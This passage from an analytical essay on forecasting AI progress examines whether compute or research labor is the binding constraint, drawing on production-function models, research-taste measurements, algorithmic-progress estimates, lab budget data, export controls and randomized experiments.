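The small figure for σ makes sense within the model, because the capability return would be 1.35, still above 1, even if σ were 0. But this σ describes how well one research task can replace another, and the model contains no experiment compute, so its results are not evidence that a shortage of experiment compute is unimportant.

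### Better researchers

In the AI Futures Model, research taste multiplies the output of labor and compute together, so doubling taste doubles research effort even if σ is 0. A lab short of chips may therefore gain more from improving its research taste, if it can, than from adding any number of coders.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of taste, which is how well a researcher designs experiments and interprets the results. Its eight AI research tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. On each task, the researcher being tested, a human or an AI, described experiments to a separate coding agent, which wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, with 40 hours of computing per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared the AI models with the best expert attempt on each task.

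The compute multiplier compares how much compute the expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, without acceleration, so models have mostly become quicker at reaching good results.

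TasteVal treats taste as a multiplier on compute. When compute is the binding constraint, this gives much the same answer as treating taste as a multiplier on all research output. For the lab with a hundred times the labor and ρ = −1, raising taste 2.3-fold increases output from 1.98 to 4.5, because better taste raises the ceiling that extra labor had already reached.

TasteVal also provides some direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher total cost. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Predicting results can also save compute, because a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. When they asked models to predict the results of experiments that others had run, the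 best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess and the unavoidable noise.

TasteVal's tasks have quick, reliable scores, which makes them much easier to check than most research at a frontier lab. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also does not test the ability to choose which problems to work on. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

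If the trend continued and the untested parts of taste improved as quickly, forecasts would change substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings. The probability that improvements in taste alone would keep speeding up progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

They made a similar change to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Better taste makes experiment compute about 15% more productive for each point on the capabilities index. That makes the loop self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI does all the research, but if a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would stall once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

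### Evidence from inside the labs

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the unusual strength of a new model to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building successor models a major factor in the lab's recent gains. METR's estimate for Anthropic also points to a larger effect from AI's help.

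DeepMind's report fits a low σ, since extra code is of little use if there aren't enough chips to run experiments. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so the report also fits a shortage of human attention, which more chips would not fix.

Code is also only part of a researcher's work. METR (2026) uses Cobb-Douglas and CES functions to estimate how much growth in code output raises researcher productivity, treating code and all other work as the two inputs. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If code and other work had equal weights, this would make a researcher 2.8 times as productive under Cobb-Douglas and 1.8 times under CES with ρ = −1. If code had a weight of a quarter, the figures would be 1.7 and 1.3. Lines of code probably overstate the gain too, since much of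 what AI writes may be of low value.

How labs divide their chips between AI coders and experiments is another clue, because a chip running one is not running the other. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so the growth does not show how large it is now. But the growth suggests that OpenAI found AI labor more valuable than the experiments it displaced.

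Hiring data suggest that adding people still helps. Total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year. If σ were 0 and compute were already the binding input, new researchers would add nothing and labs would be wasting money on them. The figures are weak evidence of how far σ is above 0, because they include sales and support staff and some of the hiring may have been for future compute.

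Researchers' pay can be small relative to the price of the compute they direct, which helps explain why labs compete for them even when chips are scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn valued an expert's time at $119 an hour and an H100's at $2.50. A researcher who directs 1,000 H100s uses $2,500 of compute an hour and needs to make it only about 5% more productive to justify that salary. Someone paid ten times as much would need to make it about 1.5 times as productive, which is far less than the 3.7-fold difference in taste assumed in the AI Futures Model between the median researcher and the best in a thousand. But a $119-an-hour researcher with only ten H100s would have to make them nearly six times as productive, so good researchers are worth most to labs that already have a lot of compute.

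## Would algorithms still improve if compute grew more slowly?

Researchers test algorithms by running experiments that need compute, so slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. When forecasters vary the growth of compute, they usually leave the growth of software efficiency at its baseline, which assumes that labs would improve their algorithms just as quickly with fewer chips.

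Whether algorithmic growth depends on compute growth can change which bar in a tornado chart is longest. In the invented forecast from the second section, cutting spending growth from 0.40 to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year delayed the milestone from 6.0 years to 8.6, with algorithmic growth fixed at 0.45. That cut lowers compute growth, from spending and hardware together, from 0.55 to 0.25. If algorithmic growth changes in proportion, it falls to about 0.20 and the milestone takes 13.2 years. With spending growth at 0.6, the milestone takes 4.4 years, compared with 5.0 when algorithmic growth is fixed. The bar for spending is then 8.8 years long instead of 3.6, and longer than the bar for the requirement.

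### How fast do algorithms improve?

In 2024 Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of 2.8-fold a year (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3). Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 2.5-fold a year, while Ho's more recent best guess is tenfold.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gain directly on small models. They took one published model recipe and one published set of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

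These training runs used about two million times less compute than GPT-4 probably took, and the results may not carry over to large models. Small models benefit more from carefully selected data because they can store less of what they learn. Patel and Han also think better recipes helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. Larger runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on model design has gone into removing these limits. A test at a fixed, small amount of compute doesn't measure the benefit of that work.

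### Gains that depend on scale

Some algorithms save little compute in small runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example using mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each token. It might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If a lab adopts the design and then scales up its training runs, part of its measured algorithmic progress depends on the extra compute.

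Davidson shows how growth in training compute can inflate the usual estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a lab trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the lab reports a 3.3-fold gain. If the lab had used only 10²⁵ FLOP with the 2026 algorithms, the old algorithms might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain at constant compute.

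This difference can determine whether a feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself without more compute. If research inputs grow threefold a year, a 3.3-fold gain implies a return to research effort of 1.10, and a 2.5-fold gain implies 0.83. The return must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself, if its other links neither strengthen nor weaken it. Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice, because labs probably measure their progress every few months, and compute that grows threefold a year grows only 1.3-fold in three months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Davidson has heard rumored, the correction would matter even less, because reducing that figure by a quarter leaves a return of 1.8.

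Even with an unbiased measurement of algorithmic progress, the rate could fall if labs had less compute for experiments. Past data offer little evidence of how far it would fall, because labs' inputs have all grown together.

### A forecast in which compute drives algorithms

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic research. It has two equations:

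time horizon = F(A × C)

A′ = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and A′ is how fast it rises. C is training compute, E is experiment compute, β is the difficulty exponent, and λ sets how much a given increase in experiment compute adds to research. F is an unspecified function that converts effective compute into time horizon.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If software improves too quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and the growth rate falls. If software improves too slowly, the growth rate rises. It therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

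growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are yearly rates on a logarithmic scale. If experiment and training compute keep constant shares of a lab's total, both grow at the same rate, and effective compute grows (1 + λ/β) times as fast as compute. The paper also notes that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, this means that F is a power law, so the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizon halves too.

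For example, suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows 11.6-fold. Halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale reduces it to 1.8-fold. If a sweep held algorithmic growth at 3.5-fold, effective compute would then grow 6.4-fold. In this model, algorithmic growth also falls, to 1.9-fold, and effective compute grows only 3.4-fold.

The authors tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size and training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. If F is a power law, each family's time horizons should fall on a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every family. The authors estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully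 than METR usually does. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

The lines flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The Chinchilla formula was used to calculate how much compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best mix of text and parameters. With that adjustment, the single slope explained 95%.

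The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and the authors do not consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation. Comparing models that use the same algorithms cannot show whether algorithmic research needs more compute, the assumption that matters most for a slowdown.

Once the slope is known, the growth in time horizon that training compute does not explain can be attributed to algorithms. The paper's resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year.

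### The delays the model projects

One projection of a slowdown uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. OpenAI's compute then grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

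A slowdown delays a milestone more when less of the progress towards it happens before the slowdown. Suppose time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone that is three doublings away when the slowdown starts arrives 21 months late, and one that is seven doublings away arrives 49 months late. If time horizon now doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, more of the doublings will happen before 2028 and the delays will be shorter. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would not change the date for forecasters who expect AI to automate research in 2027.

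The paper also considers adding researchers as a second input, combined with experiment compute under Cobb-Douglas. If staff growth slows along with compute, the result does not change. If staff growth continues, it offsets part of the slowdown. In the invented forecast, with spending growth cut to 0.1 and labor growing as before, the milestone takes:

| What drives algorithmic progress | Algorithmic growth | Years |
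|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the cut affects | 0.45 | 8.6 |
| Compute and labor, labor share 0.35 | 0.29 | 11.1 |
| Compute and labor, labor share 0.12 | 0.23 | 12.4 |
| Compute alone | 0.20 | 13.2 |

(The two labor shares are the ends of METR's range. The calculation assumes that labor grew as fast as compute before the cut.)

AI could also make research labor grow faster. In the example with 3.3-fold growth in compute, keeping algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year after the slowdown would require research labor to grow tenfold a year if the labor share is 0.35, and more than 250-fold if it is 0.12. A lab might manage tenfold growth for a while if AI does most of the research. The main model assumes that AI does not speed up the growth of research labor.

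### Training compute as a stock or a flow

The usual definition of effective compute still works under a gradual slowdown, but not under a sudden cut. Many forecasting models, including the AI Futures Model and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, treat training compute as a stock and multiply all the compute a lab has ever used by current software efficiency. This implies that a new algorithm improves the results of compute the lab used years ago, although the lab would have to repeat that training to get the benefit.

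The alternative treats training compute as a flow. Each year's compute counts at the software efficiency of that year, and the lab's effective compute is the running total. Suppose a lab has used 100 units of training compute with a software efficiency of 1. Its efficiency then triples, and it uses another 100 units, or only 10 if its compute has been cut tenfold:

| Method | 100 new units | 10 new units |
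|---|---|---|
| Stock: 3 × (100 + new units) | 600 | 330 |
| Flow: 100 + 3 × new units | 400 | 130 |

On a logarithmic scale, the cut makes progress 1.5 times slower under the stock method and 5.3 times slower under the flow method, even though the algorithms improve equally in every case. The stock method understates the effect because most of the gain comes from applying better software to compute the lab used before the cut. Reducing the stock tenfold would overstate the effect, because the lab's estimated capability would immediately fall by more than half even though it still has its best model.

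The two methods give similar forecasts as long as compute grows quickly. If a lab adds ten times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before, the latest year accounts for about 90% of the total, so the way the model counts older compute matters little. Testing small changes around the baseline would therefore not reveal the problem.

### What a tenfold cut would do

A 2026 analysis modified the AI Futures Model to treat training compute as a flow, then cut all of a lab's research compute tenfold, including compute for experiments, running AI researchers and final training runs. Progress slowed by a median factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The baseline was a lab whose compute stops growing at the same moment, so the slowdown would be larger relative to a lab that keeps adding chips.

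A short derivation explains most of this result. Let Q be the running total of effective compute, T the training compute used per year, A software efficiency and R research effort, in units that make the constants equal to 1:

Q′ = T × A

A′ / A = R / A^β

The pace of progress is the growth rate of Q, which equals T × A / Q. If T falls tenfold, the pace immediately falls tenfold too. It then partly recovers, because software (A) keeps improving while Q grows slowly. As long as T stays constant, T × A grows only as fast as A, so the pace settles at the growth rate of software.

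A lab whose compute is cut by a factor of k progresses N times more slowly than a lab with its full compute, when the two are compared at the same Q.

1. The pace is T × A / Q. The smaller lab has the same Q, a T that is k times smaller and a pace that is N times slower, so its software must be k/N times as efficient as the other lab's.
2. Its research effort is k^ε times smaller, where ε is the elasticity of research effort to compute.
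3. Its software is more advanced, so further improvements are harder to find, by a factor of (k/N)^β.

The growth rate of software falls for both of the last two reasons, which gives

N = k^ε × (k/N)^β

and, after collecting the powers of N,

N = k^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

If β is close to 0, improvements do not get harder, and N is k^ε, which reflects only the loss of research effort. If β is very large, software hardly improves whatever the lab does, and N approaches k, the full tenfold slowdown. With k = 10, ε = 0.5 and β = 1, N is 10^0.75, or 5.6. When the smaller lab reaches a given capability, its software is 1.8 times as efficient as the other lab's was at that capability, which makes up for part of the missing hardware.

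Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the current rate of software progress, because that rate determines β. If research effort has been growing threefold a year, then β is ln 3 divided by the logarithm of yearly software growth:

| Software growth per year | Implied β | Slowdown from a tenfold cut, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 10-fold | 0.48 | 4.6 |
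| 50-fold | 0.28 | 4.1 |

Ho's range for software growth, from 2- to 50-fold, changes the slowdown by only about a third. The other main source of uncertainty is ε, the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, which is based on a poll of AI researchers. The formula also assumes that ε stays constant throughout the cut, but if compute is hard to replace, ε rises as compute gets scarcer. Under a CES function with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort 5.5-fold and makes progress 7.4 times slower. With ε fixed at 0.5, the same cut reduces research effort 3.2-fold and makes progress 5.6 times slower.

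The flow method still understates the smaller lab's disadvantage. It treats training as one continuous run, but labs sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

### The acceleration of 2026

While forecasters debated how a slowdown would affect progress, one measure of progress sped up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

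Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

The usual scaling laws predict the opposite. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes loss as falling along a power law in compute. With the Chinchilla exponents from the section on data, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 29% of the loss that remains above the floor, so each increase lowers loss by less than the one before. To make loss fall seven times as fast from the same level, a lab would need seven times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. If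 effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, its growth would have had to jump to ten-million-fold a year. That is not plausible, so either OpenAI's pretraining had been progressing unusually slowly before 2026 or something besides effective compute lowered the loss.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had been progressing slowly. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then released two years of accumulated research in one model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. According to gw, OpenAI could then have used spare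 compute for larger runs, since a very large run takes three or four months and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

If gw is right, the seven-fold figure mostly reflects a lab catching up, and the rate will not last. The episode would also illustrate the flow method well. Algorithms kept improving while pretraining compute stood still, but the gains reached a model only when OpenAI trained one with the new algorithms. The episode would not show that research could continue without more compute for experiments, because OpenAI's total compute kept growing during those years.

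AI assistance with research is another possible cause, and both could have contributed. OpenAI's chart cannot separate them because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. For example, GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that came out about a year earlier. If GPT-5.5 used a tenth of the compute, algorithms or data account for the reduction, but if it used the same amount, they contributed nothing to this measure.

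Part of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well. That could hide early progress and make the first line look too flat, but it would not explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. Labs can also lower their loss on code by putting more code in the training data, without improving their models more generally.

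Loss also measures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), the Anthropic chief science officer who published the company's loss curve in December, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly moving. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

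In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad capability indexes did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

Capability growth has also sped up at different times in different labs. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into 2026, points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could have come from adopting reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, rather than from AI speeding up research. A one-time gain like this would not protect a lab from a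 later compute shortage.

The recent record is evidence against the strictest version of the compute slowdown model. In the paper's data, OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. The more recent time horizon doubling every four months is eightfold growth a year, so the model implies that compute growth should also have risen to about eightfold. But the world's stock of AI computing power grew only about 3.3-fold. Progress can therefore speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, whether because of reinforcement learning, AI assistance or better data.

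But compute was growing quickly throughout this period, so we can't tell from the acceleration how much of the progress would continue if that growth stopped. Under gw's account, spare compute even helped cause the acceleration. A forecaster can still treat the two extreme assumptions, fixed algorithmic progress and progress proportional to compute, as bounds for a slowdown in which AI labor does not surge. In the invented forecast, those bounds are 8.6 and 13.2 years.

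## How can an analyst check a claimed bottleneck?

The gap between 8.6 and 13.2 years in the invented forecast comes from an assumption about how much algorithms depend on compute. A sweep can't show which version of that assumption is right, but evidence from outside the model can help. If an input is binding, buyers should pay a premium for it and labs should shift their budgets toward it. Labs that lose access to it should fall behind, and teams given more of it in an experiment should achieve more. Each of these signs can also have another cause.

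### Prices and queues

A company that is short of a binding input will pay much more for it than it costs to make, and will wait for delivery. Memory is the clearest recent example. SK Hynix earned an 80% operating margin while its customers queued for supply.

A high price alone is weak evidence of a bottleneck, because a dominant seller can charge one even when it has plenty of stock. Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips is not competitive because Nvidia's share is so large. High prices together with long waits are better evidence of scarcity, but double ordering can produce both. Suppose a chip designer needs 100,000 stacks of HBM, fears partial deliveries, and orders 100,000 from each of the three makers, planning to cancel the excess. The makers then have orders for 300,000. If together they can deliver 90,000 on time, the real shortage is 10%, but it looks like 70%. Buyers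 who expect prices to rise can have a similar effect by buying early and stockpiling. Forss (2026) warns in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

Two checks can help distinguish a real shortage from over-ordering by buyers who fear one. The first is whether buyers have committed money they can't get back, since few would pay in advance for three times what they need. The second is whether the goods are being installed in data centers or stored in warehouses.

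Queues inside a lab are harder to interpret. When Forethought asked AI researchers what would limit progress if AI supplied abundant research labor, most named the time that experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. But any busy cluster has a queue. If jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait, measured in average job lengths, is

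wait = u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the cluster is busy. At 90%, the average job waits nine times as long as it takes to run, even though the cluster is idle a tenth of the time. Researchers may also submit jobs that they would drop if they had to pay for them. A manager would learn more by asking whether a team would give up its next hire in exchange for more chips.

### What labs buy at the margin

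When a lab sets its budget, it can move money to the uses it thinks would achieve more, so the way it divides the budget shows what it believes about its own bottlenecks.

The best data concern how labs divide their research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what the companies' released models had cost to train, using the computation in each run, how busy the chips were, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They then compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI:

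| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

This is good evidence against the claim that the size of the final run was OpenAI's bottleneck in 2024. Experiments and final runs can use much the same chips, so OpenAI could have made its final runs several times larger by running fewer experiments, but it chose not to. If progress is proportional to Eᵃ × Tᵇ, where E is experiment compute and T is compute for final runs, the best split gives final runs a share of b / (a + b). OpenAI therefore acted as if 1% more experiment compute would add about nine times as much progress as 1% more compute for final runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such shares show what a company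 believes about its returns even if it has not found the best split, though the belief could be wrong.

The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If chips are half as busy during experiments as during final runs, those runs took about 18% of the computation OpenAI performed, instead of 10%. The remaining 90% of spending also includes synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Of the companies studied, only OpenAI was at the frontier, and one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost.

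The same test is weaker when it compares compute with people. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which leaves $2.9 billion for everything else. If all of that had gone to researchers, labor would have been 41% of research spending, so by the spending-share method the elasticity of research effort to labor was at most about 0.4. The true figure should be lower because some of the money paid for sales staff and offices, but it could be higher if the $9.7 billion total leaves out pay in shares.

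Trades between companies are also evidence of their bottlenecks. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, now rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Those chips were apparently worth more to SpaceX's competitors than to SpaceX, which suggests that compute was more binding for the renters, though SpaceX may have just wanted the cash. According to the same analysis, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Part of that compute will serve customers, so the increase does not show how short of compute OpenAI's researchers are.

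An input can also be scarce worldwide without being the binding constraint on a particular lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. A leading lab can therefore get more chips during a global shortage by outbidding other users, so its constraint is money.

### Chinese labs and the export controls

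In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls are close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one input for some labs but not others. If compute is tightly binding, Chinese labs should have fallen well behind.

Chinese models have stayed behind American ones, but not by much. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

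Seven months is a much smaller gap than the difference in compute would suggest. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, and OpenAI's figure is for a slightly earlier period. In the compute slowdown model from the previous section, a lab's own compute drives its algorithms. If two labs' compute grows 3.3-fold a year and one has 35 times less, that lab is

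ln 35 / ln 3.3 ≈ 3.0 years

behind. For a 23-fold difference, the lag is 2.6 years. The comparison is rough because larger Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, probably have much more compute than either of these two. Even so, something besides a lab's own compute must explain part of the difference.

It could be that labor and better algorithms replace compute easily, but there are other explanations:

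- Followers can skip experiments. A lab that knows which ideas worked does not have to pay for the ones that failed. In principle, a lab could match OpenAI's released models with about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent more than three quarters of theirs on other things, so they had not skipped everything.
- Methods spread. Epoch AI lists gossip, researchers who change jobs, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release.
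- Labs can distill stronger models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.
- Chinese labs may have more compute than the controls suggest. MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud companies and Z.ai rents most of its own, so chip imports are a poor guide to what either of them uses.

All four make compute look less important than it is for a lab at the frontier, which has nobody to copy. Chinese labs' progress is therefore good evidence that a follower can make progress with much less compute, but weak evidence that a leader could.

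The size of the gap also depends on how analysts measure it. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. This percentage is a poor measure of the gap in time, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close.

Several other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. These partly overlap with the Chinese comparison. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions labs cannot train on. This suggests that public scores understate the lag. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

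The trend in the gap between open and closed models may be more informative than the gap's size. If compute were tightly binding, the gap should widen as the closed labs pull further ahead in compute. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert finds it surprising that the gap has not widened on benchmarks. He also thinks closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, so benchmark scores may not capture part of the expected gap.

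### Randomized experiments

An experimenter who assigns an input at random does not have to account for other differences between labs. Researchers have used several such experiments to measure how much extra labor AI tools supply.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. By contrast, *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. Less experienced developers gained the most. Researchers at a frontier lab probably have more in common with the 16 experienced developers.

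METR (2026) repeated its experiment with newer tools and found the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier, though its intervals did not rule out a slowdown. The study lost developers who did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The random assignment was still fair for the tasks they submitted, but those tasks left out many where AI helps most.

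Randomizing one variable also does not separate the effects of inputs that change together. *Scaling laws for economic impacts* randomly assigned workers to AI models and found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 5.9% reduction in task time. It attributed 56% of the yearly improvement to compute and 44% to algorithms. Random assignment makes the estimated effect of each model credible, but the split depends on comparing models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms.

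To measure σ, an experiment has to vary labor and compute separately. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers random compute budgets and recording how much software progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A lab could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

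The answers to those three questions show whether σ is below 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, the gains from doubling each input separately multiply to the gain from doubling both, whatever the weights. If σ is below 1, their product is smaller than the gain from doubling both. Suppose managers expect 1.2 times the progress with twice the researchers, 1.3 times with twice the compute, and 1.9 times with both. Since 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, which is below 1.9, their answers imply that σ is below 1 and each input limits how much the other can add. But the developers in Becker's study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up, so managers' guesses may not be reliable either.

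A real experiment would need large changes in the inputs to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights, doubling labor raises output 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.41-fold if σ is 1. If similar teams' results typically differ by about 50%, an experiment would need roughly 1,100 teams in each group to tell these apart reliably. Multiplying labor by ten raises output 1.8-fold and 3.2-fold respectively, so about 13 teams in each group would be enough. Labs can make a change that large by giving each team ten times as many AI agents, though not ten times as many people.

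METR (2026) has come close to this design with NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labor to make training 1% faster, then let AI agents work on the same problem and counted the cost of their tokens and experiments. The best agents beat people at budgets of up to about $3,000, above which people got more for the money. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, but that share may not reflect a compute bottleneck, because METR gave the agents constant access to four groups of H100s and thinks they used them inefficiently. Giving agents randomly chosen compute budgets would show how well extra reasoning makes up for fewer experiments.

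Such experiments would still have limits. Ho and Whitfill note that only a few companies could test whether an algorithm works at frontier scale, because the test requires a frontier-scale training run. A three-month experiment would also probably underestimate σ over several years.

### A procedure

An analyst can combine these tests with the sweeps from earlier sections:

1. Define the output and the time horizon. Chips shipped this year and the date of an Automated Coder can have different bottlenecks.
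2. Write down the production function, including a range for σ.
3. Sweep each input in both directions.
4. Vary pairs of inputs together, starting with those that labs buy in matched quantities.
5. Repeat the sweep for each year of the horizon, because slack runs out at different times.
6. Test the result against prices and queues, budgets, natural experiments and controlled experiments. Note which way each one is likely to mislead.
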